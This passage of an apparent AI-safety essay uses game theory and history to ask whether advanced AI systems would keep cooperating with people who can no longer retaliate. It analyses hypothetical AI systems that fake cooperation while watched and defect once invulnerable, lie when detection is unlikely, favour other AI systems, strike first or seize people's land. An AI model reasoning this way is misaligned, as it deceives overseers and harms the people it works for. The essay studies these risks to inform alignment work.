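Cooperating with a cooperator is at least as good as defecting if 2 ≥ 3 − 2κ, and cooperating with a defector is at least as good as defecting if 2κ ≥ 1. Both conditions reduce to κ ≥ 1/2, and siblings are exactly at this threshold. If partners meet at random, σ = 0, so the stable degree of morality is also 0 and everyone defects.

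The change from defection to cooperation can be gradual. In the working version of the paper, Alger and Weibull (2012) also consider payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. People then always defect if κ is at most 1/4, always cooperate if it is at least 2/3, and sometimes do each if it is in between. At κ = 1/2 they cooperate two-thirds of the time. Such people would also give money away in dictator games and contribute more to public goods than selfish people would, as many players in real experiments do.

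But κ does not measure concern for the partner. Suppose your partner in the stag hunt is certain to hunt hare. You get 3 if you hunt hare too and nothing if you hunt stag. With κ = 1, however, you compare the payoff if both of you hunted stag, 4, with the payoff if both hunted hare, 3, so you hunt stag. You get nothing, and your partner is no better off. An altruist who valued both payoffs equally would hunt hare.

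The theorem also predicts people's behaviour better than their motives. It shows that an established population can resist newcomers who act differently. But someone who acts the same way for another reason earns the same payoff, so selection can't favour one motive over the other. A person who values a partner's gains more than half as much as their own would cooperate in this prisoner's dilemma, and so would someone who cooperates out of habit. Assortment can therefore explain why relatives and neighbours help one another, but not whether they do so from love, principle or routine.

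### Helping without checking the cost

We can look for differences in motive by examining how people decide whether to help. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) starts from the observation that we trust people more when they agree to help before asking how much trouble it will be. For example, a colleague who agrees to proofread a paper without asking how long it is makes a better impression than one who asks first.

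Their model is the *envelope game*. In each round, Ann receives an envelope containing the amount she would gain by defecting. The amount is low, *cₗ*, with probability *p* and high, *cₕ*, with probability 1 − *p*. She can look inside before she decides. If she cooperates, she gets *a* and her partner Bob gets *b*. If she defects, she gets the amount in the envelope and Bob suffers a loss. Bob sees whether she looked and what she did, then leaves or stays. If he stays, there is another round with probability *w*.

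Let a = 1 and w = 0.9, and let the temptation be 2 in 80% of rounds and 30 in the rest. If Ann always cooperates without looking, she gets 1 per round for ten rounds on average, or 10 in total. If Bob leaves whenever she looks, then once she has looked she might as well take whatever is in the envelope, which is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 on average. She therefore does better by not looking.

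If Bob left only when she defected, she would look every time and take the 30 as soon as it came up. If Bob gains 1 when she cooperates and loses 5 when she defects, he would then average 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 per round, which is worse than having no partner.

In general, cooperating without looking is an equilibrium if

a/(1 − w) ≥ p·cₗ + (1 − p)·cₕ.

The left side is the value of the whole relationship, and the right side is the average temptation. Cooperating after looking requires the relationship to be worth at least the largest temptation, a/(1 − w) ≥ cₕ. When the relationship's value lies between the average and the largest temptation, Bob can rely only on a partner who doesn't look.

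Cooperating without looking can spread even if nobody understands why it works. When Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, many settled on cooperating without looking. Others ended in permanent defection, which is always an equilibrium of the game. In another version of the model, Ann also learns by looking whether she is likely to meet Bob again. She then does better by not checking whether anyone will be able to return the favor, which could explain why some people are kind to strangers they will never see again.

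Bob has to be able to tell whether Ann looked. People often can, because someone who deliberates takes longer to answer and may blush or stammer. In one experiment that Hoffman and colleagues cite, people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet at once than of someone who hesitated first. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, found that people calculated less when others could observe how they made their decisions. This supports the theory, but also suggests that some people refrain from calculating partly because others are watching.

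Hoffman and colleagues conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only about the benefits to others earn trust that outweighs the occasional heavy loss. Their model only explains why an agent might ignore what it could lose by helping, which it could do out of pride or religious duty as well as affection. Affection may simply have been the easiest way for evolution to stop people from considering their own losses.

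### Caring about those who care in the same way

Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, propose an agent that doesn't need visible preferences or assortment, because it infers what others value from what they do. They call it the Bayesian Reciprocator, after Bayes' rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. Its utility is

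Uᵢ = Rᵢ + Σⱼ Bᵢⱼ·Rⱼ,

where Rᵢ is its own payoff, Rⱼ is another player's payoff, and Bᵢⱼ is how likely it thinks it is that player j has the same kind of utility function. It values a player it is sure about as much as itself and a player it is sure is selfish not at all.

Suppose Bob is such an agent and can give up 1 so that Alice gains 3. He does so if 3B is more than 1, where B is the probability he assigns to her being like him. At first he puts B at 50%, with a 25% chance that she is selfish and a 25% chance that she is an unconditional altruist, so he helps. If Alice then refuses to help him, and players rarely act by mistake, B falls below 5% and he stops. But if he had refused first, her refusal would not count against her, since an agent like him would have done the same. The image-scoring rule described earlier cannot make this distinction, because it penalises anyone who refuses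 to help, even when the person refused is a cheat.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues first tested the agent in populations of ten, alongside selfish players and unconditional altruists. Every encounter had new payoffs, and players tended to copy whoever did well. Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair played at least three rounds. With nine rounds, they remained the most common as long as fewer than about 30% of actions went wrong. They also succeeded when no two players met twice, provided enough encounters took place in public. But selfish players won when observers misperceived 7.5% or more of what they saw.

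In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agent competed with tit-for-tat and other well-known strategies, including some designed for extortion. It became the most common strategy in nearly all the combinations of game length, error rate and payoffs tested. The older strategies stopped cooperating once more than 10% of moves were mistakes, while the agent kept cooperating with two or three times as many.

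These tournaments left out the opponent that matters most for AI, a selfish agent that plans ahead. Their selfish players chose whatever was best for them in the current encounter, so they never cooperated to win trust. One that planned ahead could behave like a reciprocator for a hundred rounds and defect when the gain was large enough, as Ann would if she could look inside the envelope unnoticed. This possibility counts against the argument by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues that nobody can fake a reciprocator's behaviour without becoming one.

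They also describe the agent as a "parochial cooperator", because it values only the welfare of players it takes to be like itself. People could qualify, since the agent judges players by how they treat others, whatever they are made of. However, an AI system that watched people retrain and delete other AI systems might classify people as selfish. Someone too weak to help or harm anybody would provide no evidence, so how the system treated them would depend on its initial estimate. In the tournaments, the researchers set that estimate at 50% to encourage cooperation.

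### Who could read an AI system's motives

The emotional signals Frank describes are poor evidence of a machine's motives. A language model can write warm or remorseful sentences whatever its motives are, because it learned from people how to write them. Its developers only partly understand its internal calculations. Other AI systems might understand them better, especially if they were built in the same way.

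If so, selection would favour loyalty to other AI systems over loyalty to people. Suppose that AI systems recognise a disloyal system 90% of the time and people do so 40% of the time. A loyal system gets 2, while under the earlier formula, 3 − 2q, a system averages 1.2 if it cheats other AI systems and 2.2 if it cheats people. Better tools for inspecting AI systems could make loyalty to people the better strategy, as long as people kept using the tools. Frank's model suggests that people might check less as the systems became more trustworthy. Hendrycks similarly fears that years without an accident would make oversight seem wasteful.

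Even motives that others can read needn't amount to concern, because, as Soares pointed out, an agent can win allies without being kind.

### Copies and people

For copies of an AI system that deal mainly with one another, σ would be close to 1. By Alger and Weibull's theorem, selection would then favour systems that act towards each other almost exactly as they would want every copy to act. This would be an unusually strong form of cooperation, but it would do little for people. In the example from the first section, an AI system gains 5 by clearing land where people live, and the people lose 8. The system's π includes only its own gain. Even with κ = 1, the system clears the land, because its payoff if every copy did the same would still be 5.

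Shared culture may explain why an AI system starts out with human norms, but it doesn't make selection preserve those norms towards people. One could argue that AI systems and people are relatives of a kind, since Alger and Weibull count shared cultural ancestors as a source of assortment and language models learned their norms from human writing. However, σ depends on whether a *new* variant tends to meet itself. If a company's retraining makes its system slightly more ruthless, the system's copies share that change, but people don't.

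People might still benefit if AI systems followed one rule for everybody. Suppose a system meets a copy of itself in 90% of prisoner's dilemmas and a cooperative human in the rest. Its average payoff is 2 if it always cooperates and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 if it always defects, so a system that couldn't tell copies from people would do better by cooperating with both. A system that could tell them apart and defected only on people would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 2.1. Selection would therefore favour telling them apart unless doing so reduced the system's average payoff by more than 0.1, and AI systems will presumably find it easy to recognise a human.

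### Whether AI systems would stop calculating

Millidge thought that limited computing power might keep AI systems from working out every opportunity to cheat. The envelope game gives a different reason not to calculate, which would remain even if calculation took no effort. Ann avoids looking in the envelope because Bob would leave if she did.

This gives a clever AI system a reason to be uncalculating only towards partners who can detect calculation. People detect it in one another through delays and signs of strain, but a machine could weigh up a betrayal in a fraction of a second. People would need access to its records, or would have to build it so that it never received information about what it could gain. Machines could become more trustworthy than people in that respect, because a program without that information can't use it to decide whether to cooperate. AI systems that inspected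 one another's code could offer each other the same assurance.

The relationship must also be worth more to Ann than the average temptation. With the numbers above, the relationship is worth 10 and the average temptation is 7.6. If Bob's cooperation were worth 0.7 per round instead of 1, the relationship would be worth 7, and she would do better to open the envelope and take what was inside.

People and AI systems might also come to follow cooperative rules in different ways. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* points out that many models of cultural evolution assume that people copy whoever is successful, which makes sense mainly for someone who doesn't understand the game. Humans may have acquired some norms this way and kept them without knowing what they were for. An AI system that understood the game from the start could skip the copying and keep only the rules that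 served its purposes.

### Whether training resembles selection

All of these models describe populations in which some types leave more copies than others. Developers mostly train AI systems by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly makes small changes to the billions of numbers in a neural network to improve its score. This doesn't require a population of competing systems, and the developers choose how the network is scored. Something closer to selection happens afterwards, when companies keep and copy the systems that succeed.

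The difference matters most when developers train copies of a system against each other, a method called self-play. Let x be the probability that one copy cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma and y the probability that the other does. The first copy's average payoff is

π(x, y) = 1 − x + 2y.

If developers score each copy on its own payoff and treat the other copy's behaviour as fixed, raising x lowers the score, so training pushes both copies towards defection. This happens even though the copies are identical and always meet each other, which under natural selection would mean σ = 1 and full cooperation. If developers instead score the copies on their combined payoff, 2 + x + y, training pushes both towards cooperation. The developers' choice of score therefore determines whether training favours cooperation, much as assortment determines whether natural selection does in Alger and Weibull's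 theorem.

It can also include people, which assortment can't. Developers could subtract from a system's score any harm it does to humans, even humans who have nothing to offer and can't tell what the system is thinking. This is the only condition considered here that people could use to direct concern towards themselves. Selection among competing AI systems would tend to direct any concern towards other AI systems, because those are the partners most like them and best able to tell what they are thinking.

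If a system that cares about people and one that calculates that kindness will score well act alike in training, they get the same score. Which one training produces may depend on which is easier to reach from the network's starting weights. Evolution had to work through genes, which can't specify every helpful act in advance, so it may have had to rely on broad feelings such as sympathy, which people then extended to strangers. Gradient descent changes the whole network directly and can fit much narrower habits.

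The order of learning could matter too. A system that can't yet plan can't fake concern for later advantage, so developers might have a better chance of instilling real concern early, before calculated cooperation would score just as well in training. But developers today usually start with a model already trained on a great deal of text about strategy and deception.

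## Whether cooperation lasts when one side cannot retaliate

An AI system that cooperates without caring about people is safe for them only as long as it would lose more than it gained by harming them. In a repeated game, that loss comes from retaliation. People can retaliate against today's AI systems by switching them off, but they may be unable to retaliate against much more capable ones.

### Raising one side's punishment payoff

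In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Each player has to meet this condition separately. Keep T at 3 and R at 2 for both, and suppose that a strong player has less and less to fear from a weak one, so that only the strong player's P rises:

| Strong player's P | What retaliation costs it per round (R − P) | Patience it needs (δ) |
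|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 2/3 |
| 1.8 | 0.2 | 5/6 |
| 2 or more | nothing | no δ is enough |

The weak player still needs a δ of only 1/2 to cooperate. But if δ is 0.7 and the strong player's P is 1.8, the strong player would break a bargain that the weak player would keep. A weak player who knows this has no reason to cooperate, so both defect. The strong player then gets 1.8 instead of 2, while the weak player gets 1 instead of 2, a loss five times as large.

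As the strong player's P rises, cooperation can become more unequal before it ends, because the weak player could try to save the bargain by accepting worse terms. Like Ann in the folk theorem example, it could let the strong player defect in every third round, so that the strong player averages 2.33 and the weak one 1.33. If the strong player is patient enough, this bargain can survive even when the strong player's P is 2.2, which is too high for equal cooperation. The most the weak player can concede is a defection in every second round, which gives the strong player 2.5 and leaves the weak player with 1, the same as it would get without a bargain. No concession can save the bargain once the strong player's P reaches 2.5.

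P could rise for an AI system if people lost the ability to damage it or switch it off, or if it found substitutes for them. If a player who betrays a partner can find an equally good one for 80% of later rounds, its P is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* notes that people choose partners for their wealth and productivity as well as for their willingness to cooperate, so a loyal partner with little to contribute may be easy to replace. Machines that could do everything people do would raise the 80% to 100%. P could also rise if people owned something worth more to the system than their cooperation. If seizing their land and power stations would bring it 2.6 per round, it would do better to take them, however patient it was.

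### Unequal players in theory and in an experiment

In *Social dilemmas among unequals* (2019), Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues studied repeated games between players who differ in wealth. In a simple version, two players receive tokens in every round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each token put in returns 0.8 to each player. The contributor therefore loses 0.2 tokens, while the other player gains 0.8.

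Suppose the two players receive 100 tokens between them. The richer player's payoffs (or either player's, if they are equally rich) are then:

| Division of tokens | Both contribute everything (R) | Only the other player contributes (T) | Neither contributes (P) | Patience needed (δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 1/4 |
| 75 and 25 | 80 | 95 | 75 | 3/4 |
| 80 and 20 | 80 | 96 | 80 | no δ is enough |

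When one player has 75 and the other 25, the richer player gains 15 at once by ceasing to contribute and loses only 5 in each later round. The poorer player would lose 55 in each later round, so a δ of only 1/12 is enough to keep them contributing. At 80 and 20, the richer player gets 80 whether or not the two cooperate, so the poorer player's threat to stop contributing gives the richer player no reason to cooperate. Hauser and colleagues prove that in a wide class of such games, unless another round is certain, full cooperation cannot be an equilibrium when one player has nearly everything, because the others have too little to withhold.

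They then recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. In some pairs, one player's contributions grew more than the other's. Hauser and colleagues report these averages for the 203 pairs that finished, where the surplus is the amount by which the players' payoffs exceeded the tokens they had received:

| Treatment | Tokens | Growth factors | Share contributed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
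| Full equality | 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Unequal tokens | 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 49.0% | 29.4% |
| Unequal productivity | 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 72.8% | 43.8% |
| Richer player more productive | 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 73.5% | 55.1% |
| Richer player less productive | 75 and 25 | 1.3 and 1.9 | 45.5% | 23.1% |

When players differed only in how many tokens they started with, the richer players earned 78.8 per round, hardly more than the 75 they could have kept by contributing nothing. The poorer players earned 50.6, twice what they started with. Contributions in these pairs fell from 54.0% in the first five rounds to 43.9% in the last five.

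Players cooperated least when the richer one was also less productive. Full cooperation would have given that player 72.5 per round, less than the 75 from not cooperating. Many of these richer players instead matched the number of tokens the poorer player contributed. In 12.4% of rounds, both contributed 25 tokens, which was everything the poorer player had and a third of what the richer one had. That gives the richer player 90 and the poorer one 40. This arrangement can be an equilibrium when contributing equal shares of their tokens can't, as can the bargain in which the weak player lets the strong one defect in every third round.

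More encouragingly for people, pairs in which the richer player was also the more productive one cooperated as much as equals did and created the largest surplus. Advanced AI systems would probably be both richer and more productive than humans. With growth factors of 1.9 and 1.3, full cooperation between very patient players can last until the more productive one has about 93% of the tokens. But this is because that player gets back 0.95 of every token it contributes, so it loses almost nothing by contributing. The rules also make it share whatever its contributions produce. An AI system that could work alone and keep the whole product would have a higher P the more productive it was. The players in this experiment also could not take each other's tokens, so the worst a richer player could do was stop sharing.

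*The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) found that inequality can raise a group's total payoff when every contribution adds the same amount, but lowers it when contributions produce a benefit only above a threshold.

### Hume's powerless creatures

David Hume described the extreme case in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures, living among humans, that were so weak in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". Hume thought we ought to treat such creatures gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice. They could have no property, would keep their possessions only as long as we let them, and would have only our compassion to protect them.

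In Hume's account of justice, people keep rules about property because everyone benefits when everyone keeps them. Someone who gains nothing from another's restraint has no such reason to keep the rules. Hume thought that people's relations with animals plainly fit this description. He added that Europeans had felt so superior to the native peoples of America that they threw off the restraints of justice, and even those of humanity. His example shows that compassion can fail along with justice, even when the stronger side is wrong about how inferior the weaker side is.

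David Gauthier met the same difficulty when he tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). In his theory, moral rules are those that rational people would accept because each of them gains from doing so. Like Frank, he thought honest people do better than cheats if others can tell the two apart. Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit does not cover animals or people too severely disabled to contribute.

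Gauthier tried to rule out bargains that rest on force. He imagined masters who offer to free their slaves if the slaves go on serving them voluntarily, which would leave both sides better off than coercion does. Once free, the slaves see no reason to continue, because they agreed only under threat. Gauthier concluded that people should start bargaining from a position that nobody has improved by making others worse off. But the masters' plan fails only because they give up their power, so an AI system that kept its power over people would not face this problem.

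Martha Nussbaum argues in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories of mutual advantage are wrong about what we owe to animals and disabled people. If she is right, humans would have a claim to justice however weak they became. But an AI system could fully understand that claim without caring about it.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

The economic principle of *comparative advantage*, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817, is a reason to think that the weak always have something to offer. It holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

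Suppose an AI system can produce 100 designs or carry out 50 repairs in an hour, and a person can produce 1 design or carry out 5 repairs. In the time one repair takes, the AI system could make two designs, but the person could make only a fifth of one. If they trade at one design per repair, the person spends an hour on 5 repairs and gets 5 designs instead of 1. The AI system gives the person 5 designs and saves a tenth of an hour, in which it makes 10, for a net gain of 5.

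The person needs land and energy, however, for food, housing and warmth. Suppose that what supports the person for that hour could run the AI system for another quarter of an hour, in which it would make 25 designs:

| What the AI system does | What it gains per hour of the person's time |
|---|---|
| Leaves the person alone | 0 |
| Trades | 5 |
| Takes the land and energy | 25, minus the cost of taking them |

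Ricardo's principle compares only the first two rows. It shows that trade is better than leaving people alone, but here the AI system would do better still by taking what they live on, unless it would lose more than 20 by doing so. That loss would have to come from people's resistance or from others acting on their behalf.

People could be unable to support themselves even if the AI system never stole anything. It would pay at most 10 designs for five repairs, because it could make 10 designs in the time it saved. If AI systems were willing to pay up to 25 designs for the land and energy that support a person for an hour, someone who relied on wages could not afford them. Comparative advantage guarantees that some wage is worth paying, but that wage may be too low to live on. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1920 to about three million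 by 1960, although there were still jobs that horses could do. Unlike horses, people can own land and live on the rent, as Hanson expects them to, but only while AI systems respect their ownership.

Trade would be the better choice for an AI system if something other than energy limited what it could do. If every available chip were already running, more electricity would be of little use to the system, and it would gain more from the person's repairs. This may be the case in the first years of advanced AI, when chips are scarce and robots are clumsy. That would change once AI systems could turn land and energy into more chips and robots without much human help.

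### Trading with ants

People who doubt that AI systems would trade with humans often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand why we don't. Ants could help us by cleaning the insides of pipes, mending cracks, chasing away other insects or leaving our kitchens when asked. She estimates that a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, so a colony might keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean for about $5 a day. Light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour in America.

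We couldn't force ants to provide most of these services, since all we can do to them is kill them and take their dirt and crumbs. In Grace's view, we don't trade with them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return. They may also be unable to remember a promise for five minutes. Humans can talk to AI systems, understand an offer and keep our side of an agreement, even if we could never grasp most of what the systems think about. Grace notes that even a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be useful to ants.

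She concedes that humans would be in a weaker position than ants in one way, because ants can do things that we can't, while AI systems will probably be able to do everything we do at some point. But she sees no reason for this to happen just when AI systems become very powerful. People might keep some niche uses for a while, and even someone with no skills can sometimes help by moving out of the way.

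Her argument shows that a difference in power does not by itself end trade. Trade ends only if the weaker side also has nothing to offer, or has something the stronger side values more than its cooperation. Ants are safe from robbery because they own almost nothing we want. But when they live where we want to build, we pave over the nest, and it isn't obvious that we would stop if they could talk. We might first ask them to leave, which would be better for both sides than extermination, but they would still lose the land.

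Weak human groups have often lost their land even when they could negotiate. In 1868 the United States signed the Treaty of Fort Laramie, which reserved the Black Hills of South Dakota for the Lakota and their allies. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the hills in 1877. Both sides had understood the treaty, but the gold gave the stronger side more to gain by breaking it. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed the Sioux compensation, so the law did eventually impose some cost, but a century too late to deter the seizure. The tribes have refused the money and still want the land.

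### Whether honesty depends on the chance of getting caught

The discussion so far concerns systems that calculate whether to cooperate. Byrnes hopes to build AI systems that value honesty and kindness for their own sake, partly by giving them something like Approval Reward. But people developed their wish for approval among others who could catch and shame them. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he has a pessimist and an optimist debate whether Approval Reward would restrain a system that nobody could catch.

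The pessimist assumes that people mostly seek prestige, and argues that an extremely powerful AI system with that motive would brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it even more. The pessimist also doubts that such a system would stay honest. When Byrnes is tempted to say something untrue, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but the pessimist says he pictures this only because getting caught is possible. A sufficiently clever system could think of lies that nobody would ever detect, and nothing would then hold it back. On this view, wanting approval can make people of similar power cooperate, but it cannot make a vastly superior AI system treat people well.

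The optimist replies that wanting approval also leads to pride, which doesn't need an audience. Some people try to act in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would admire, and they don't try to brainwash that imagined admirer. The pessimist answers that pride may work for a while but needs occasional contact with people who could really catch you, because people start to think and behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power over others. The optimist thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble while governing Singapore for about thirty years. This is weak evidence that pride can last without checks, because Lee still needed votes and foreign investment, and his government detained opponents without trial. The optimist also suggests that if human virtue does need occasional checks, engineers might find out why and build a mind that doesn't need them, but the pessimist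 doubts it.

The optimist's best argument is about Byrnes's own motives. Byrnes dislikes getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he readily disagrees with people in public when he is confident he is right, knowing it will annoy them. So fear of disapproval can't be his main reason for being honest. The optimist thinks Byrnes takes pride in being honest and correct, and hates to fail at it even in private. A ruthless AI system that merely feared getting caught would be much more dangerous, because it would wait until it had a really good plan.

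Suppose a lie would gain a system 1 unit, and getting caught would feel as bad as losing 50. The system tells the truth as long as the chance of getting caught is above 2%. If the chance falls to one in a thousand, the expected shame is only 0.05 units and the system lies. If lying also hurt its pride by 2 units, it would stay honest even when nobody could ever find out. The pessimist claims that this pride would shrink towards nothing in a mind that never met anyone who could catch it.

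Byrnes concludes that some motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if designers create them the right way. A system that wanted a particular person's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest, because that person's immediate reaction depends on how honest it seems. He would rather start with an innate dislike of being confused, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He believes his own honesty developed this way. He admits he doesn't fully understand the mechanism, and his pessimist finds it terrifying to rely on something so convoluted in circumstances no human has ever faced.

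The pessimist also argues that a system that respected social norms but wanted to maximise pleasure might gradually change the norms until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist replies that a system with foresight and real pride in its virtues would notice what it was doing and disapprove. People of similar power can also object when one of them bends a norm, but people who had lost their influence could not by themselves keep the norms from changing.

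### How long power might stay divided

People might not have to rely on an AI system's pride if no single system could do as it liked. Millidge points out that a system can be stronger than any other without being stronger than all of them together. The others could then retaliate on a victim's behalf. Suppose that people's own retaliation would lower a system's payoff from 2 to only 1.8 per round. If other AI systems also stopped trading with it, and this lowered its payoff by another 0.8, its P would be back at 1 and the patience it needed to keep cooperating would fall from 5/6 to 1/2.

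Weak countries often survive because power is divided among stronger countries, some of which have reasons to defend them. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Kuwait could not defend itself, but an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. The coalition's members cared about oil and about discouraging other invasions. Divided power did not save Poland. Its neighbours Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, and each might have defended it to keep the others from growing stronger. But they could gain more by dividing Poland than by protecting it, and by 1795 they had taken all of it.

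Humans and AI systems may also be vulnerable to each other for a period, when people could still shut down data centres and AI systems could already do serious damage. Both sides would have a low P and therefore a reason to cooperate, and they might use the time to set up institutions that outlast this period. Salib and Goldstein's case for AI rights depends on such a period.

The same vulnerability could make each side afraid of the other. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) cites the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that even a short period of mutual vulnerability could push humans and AI into competition or war. He thinks trying to keep AI under control might therefore cause the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

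We can see how this might happen by giving the period an uncertain end. Suppose that people and an AI system each get 2 per round while they cooperate, that δ is 0.9, and that in each round there is a chance h that the system becomes invulnerable, after which people get nothing. Cooperation is then worth 2/(1 − 0.9(1 − h)) to people. If they strike now, they get 3 once and 1 in every later round, or 12 in total, assuming that the conflict stops the system from ever becoming invulnerable. Cooperation is worth 20 to them when h is 0 but only about 10.5 when h is 0.1, and striking first becomes the better choice once h exceeds about 7%. An AI system that could make the same calculation would have a reason to strike before people did.

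The system has different incentives. If it breaks the bargain, it too gets 12 in total, and the conflict stops it from ever becoming invulnerable. If it waits, it gets 2 per round until it becomes invulnerable and presumably at least as much afterwards, which is worth 20 or more. So it should keep cooperating however high h is, as long as it doesn't expect people to attack. It could cooperate reliably for years and then stop as soon as people could no longer hurt it, so people could infer little from its earlier cooperation about what it would do afterwards.

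Mossakowski and Grass would reduce the danger of war by negotiating with developing AI systems and gradually loosening control over them, as parents do with children. They also hope that people can offer these systems surprise, creativity and other human qualities as a reason to keep cooperating. If a system really valued these things and could get them only from people, it would still lose something by harming them. But parents loosen control once a child has learned to care about others, and a child who has only learned to behave while watched isn't ready for independence. Similarly, it is safest to find out whether an AI system cares about people or only behaves well while watched when people can still switch it off.

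## Whether norms among AI systems would cover humans

People who could no longer retaliate against an AI system would need someone else to do it for them. Other AI systems might, if their norms against robbery and killing protected people as well as AI systems. But such norms can be stable whether or not they protect people.

### Law that protects only its members

Hanson expects AI systems to respect people's property because they would rely on the same law among themselves. In the earlier example, an AI system would seize a farm unless doing so cost it a further 70. Suppose a reputation for theft would cost the system 1,000 in lost trade. It would then leave the farm alone if it thought there was more than a 7% chance that other systems would regard robbing a person as theft.

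But the systems could just as well follow the rule "never take from another AI system, and punish any system that does". Nobody would then punish the seizure of the farm, and a system that tried to do so on its own would only make enemies. Boyd and Richerson's result that punishment can stabilise almost any rule also applies to rules about whom to protect.

Human legal systems have often remained stable while excluding a class of people. In 1860 the courts of the American South enforced mortgages, wills and contracts, while the law treated almost four million people as property. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Black Americans could not be citizens. It also struck down a ban on slavery in part of the western territories, partly because the ban deprived slave owners of their property. Respect for property therefore helped keep people enslaved. AI systems that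 held land might similarly see any plan to return it to people as a threat to their property.

American law had never protected enslaved people, however, while today's law already protects most people's property, so Hanson could argue that no AI system would want to reopen the question of who may own things. But German Jews had enjoyed legal equality since 1871, and the Nazi government dispossessed them within a few years of taking power. Ernst Fraenkel, who practised law in Berlin until 1938, described in *The Dual State* (1941) how ordinary courts went on enforcing contracts and protecting property for most Germans, while the regime put Jews and its political opponents outside the law's protection. Other owners did not rebel to avoid being next, and many bought Jewish firms at a fraction of their value.

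Members of a group worry more about the exclusion of outsiders when they could be treated as outsiders themselves. Under the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, an official could hand over an alleged runaway without a jury or testimony from the accused. This also put free Black people in the North at risk, and several Northern states passed laws to obstruct the Act. AI systems could easily tell humans from machines, so they would have little reason to worry about being excluded along with humans. The distinction would be less clear if some AI systems ran on copies of human minds, or if many people had joined their brains to machines.

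Membership in a legal order also doesn't depend on being able to suffer. Companies can own property and sue although they can't feel pain, while an octopus, which probably can, has neither right. The commenter on Millidge's keynote who compared coalitions of AI systems to corporations doubted that such coalitions would include people, or even machines that have experiences.

### How excluded groups gained protection

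In *MAD Chairs*, Santos-Lang and Homan (2025) devise a game that shows how exclusion can be stable and what might end it. In the smallest version, three players repeatedly choose between two chairs, and a player wins a round by choosing a chair that nobody else chose, so at most one player can win each round. Under what they call the caste norm, the top-ranked player always gets one chair, and the other two share the other chair and lose. Neither loser can win by switching alone, because a loser who moves to the top player's chair still loses, makes the top player lose too, and lets the player left behind win.

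Taking turns is also stable, and each player then wins a third of the time. But two players can do better by ganging up on the third. Whenever it is the third player's turn to win, one of the two takes the same chair, so the third player loses and the other accomplice wins. Each accomplice now wins half the time, and the victim seems unable to play. Santos-Lang and Homan call this gaslighting. AI systems might treat people similarly by taking over all the work that requires judgment and then citing people's lack of experience as a reason not to let them decide anything.

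Santos-Lang and Homan argue that hoarding control over less intelligent players is bad play, and that developers should test whether an AI system understands this before trusting it with real control. The rules of their game favour excluded players. If the two losers under the caste norm took turns spoiling the top player's chair, each would win half the time and the top player would never win. A victim of gaslighting can repeatedly spoil the turns of the weaker accomplice, who then has a reason to change sides. Both tactics work because any player can sit in any chair. People who couldn't interfere with an AI system's power supply would have no such leverage, although Santos-Lang and Homan think it unrealistic to expect defences to prevent retribution forever.

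Slavery in the United States ended after enslaved people gained both leverage and allies. During the Civil War, many fled to the Union army, which deprived the South of their labour, and about 180,000 Black men served in that army. After the war, federal troops helped protect new Black voters in the South. When the federal government stopped enforcing their rights, Southern states took the vote away. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from more than 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904.

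Leverage may also explain other extensions of rights. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that European elites gave poorer men the vote to avoid revolution. But cattle had no such leverage, and in 1822 the British Parliament made it an offence to treat them cruelly. Their protection came entirely from people within the legal order who cared about them, and it still allowed them to be killed for food.

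### Sparing the weak in order to be spared

An AI system with no concern for people might still spare them if it expected to meet something stronger one day, such as a newer AI system or an alien civilisation. The stronger party might treat the AI system the way that system had treated those weaker than itself. Barnett makes a version of this argument, suggesting that AI systems would protect the weak because they might become obsolete themselves.

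The argument is attractive because an AI system would give up very little by sparing people. Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Suppose that an AI system controls the Sun's whole output and estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a stronger agent will spare it because it spared Earth. If being spared would let it keep 1% of that output, the expected benefit is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸ of the Sun's output, about 22 times the share that Earth receives.

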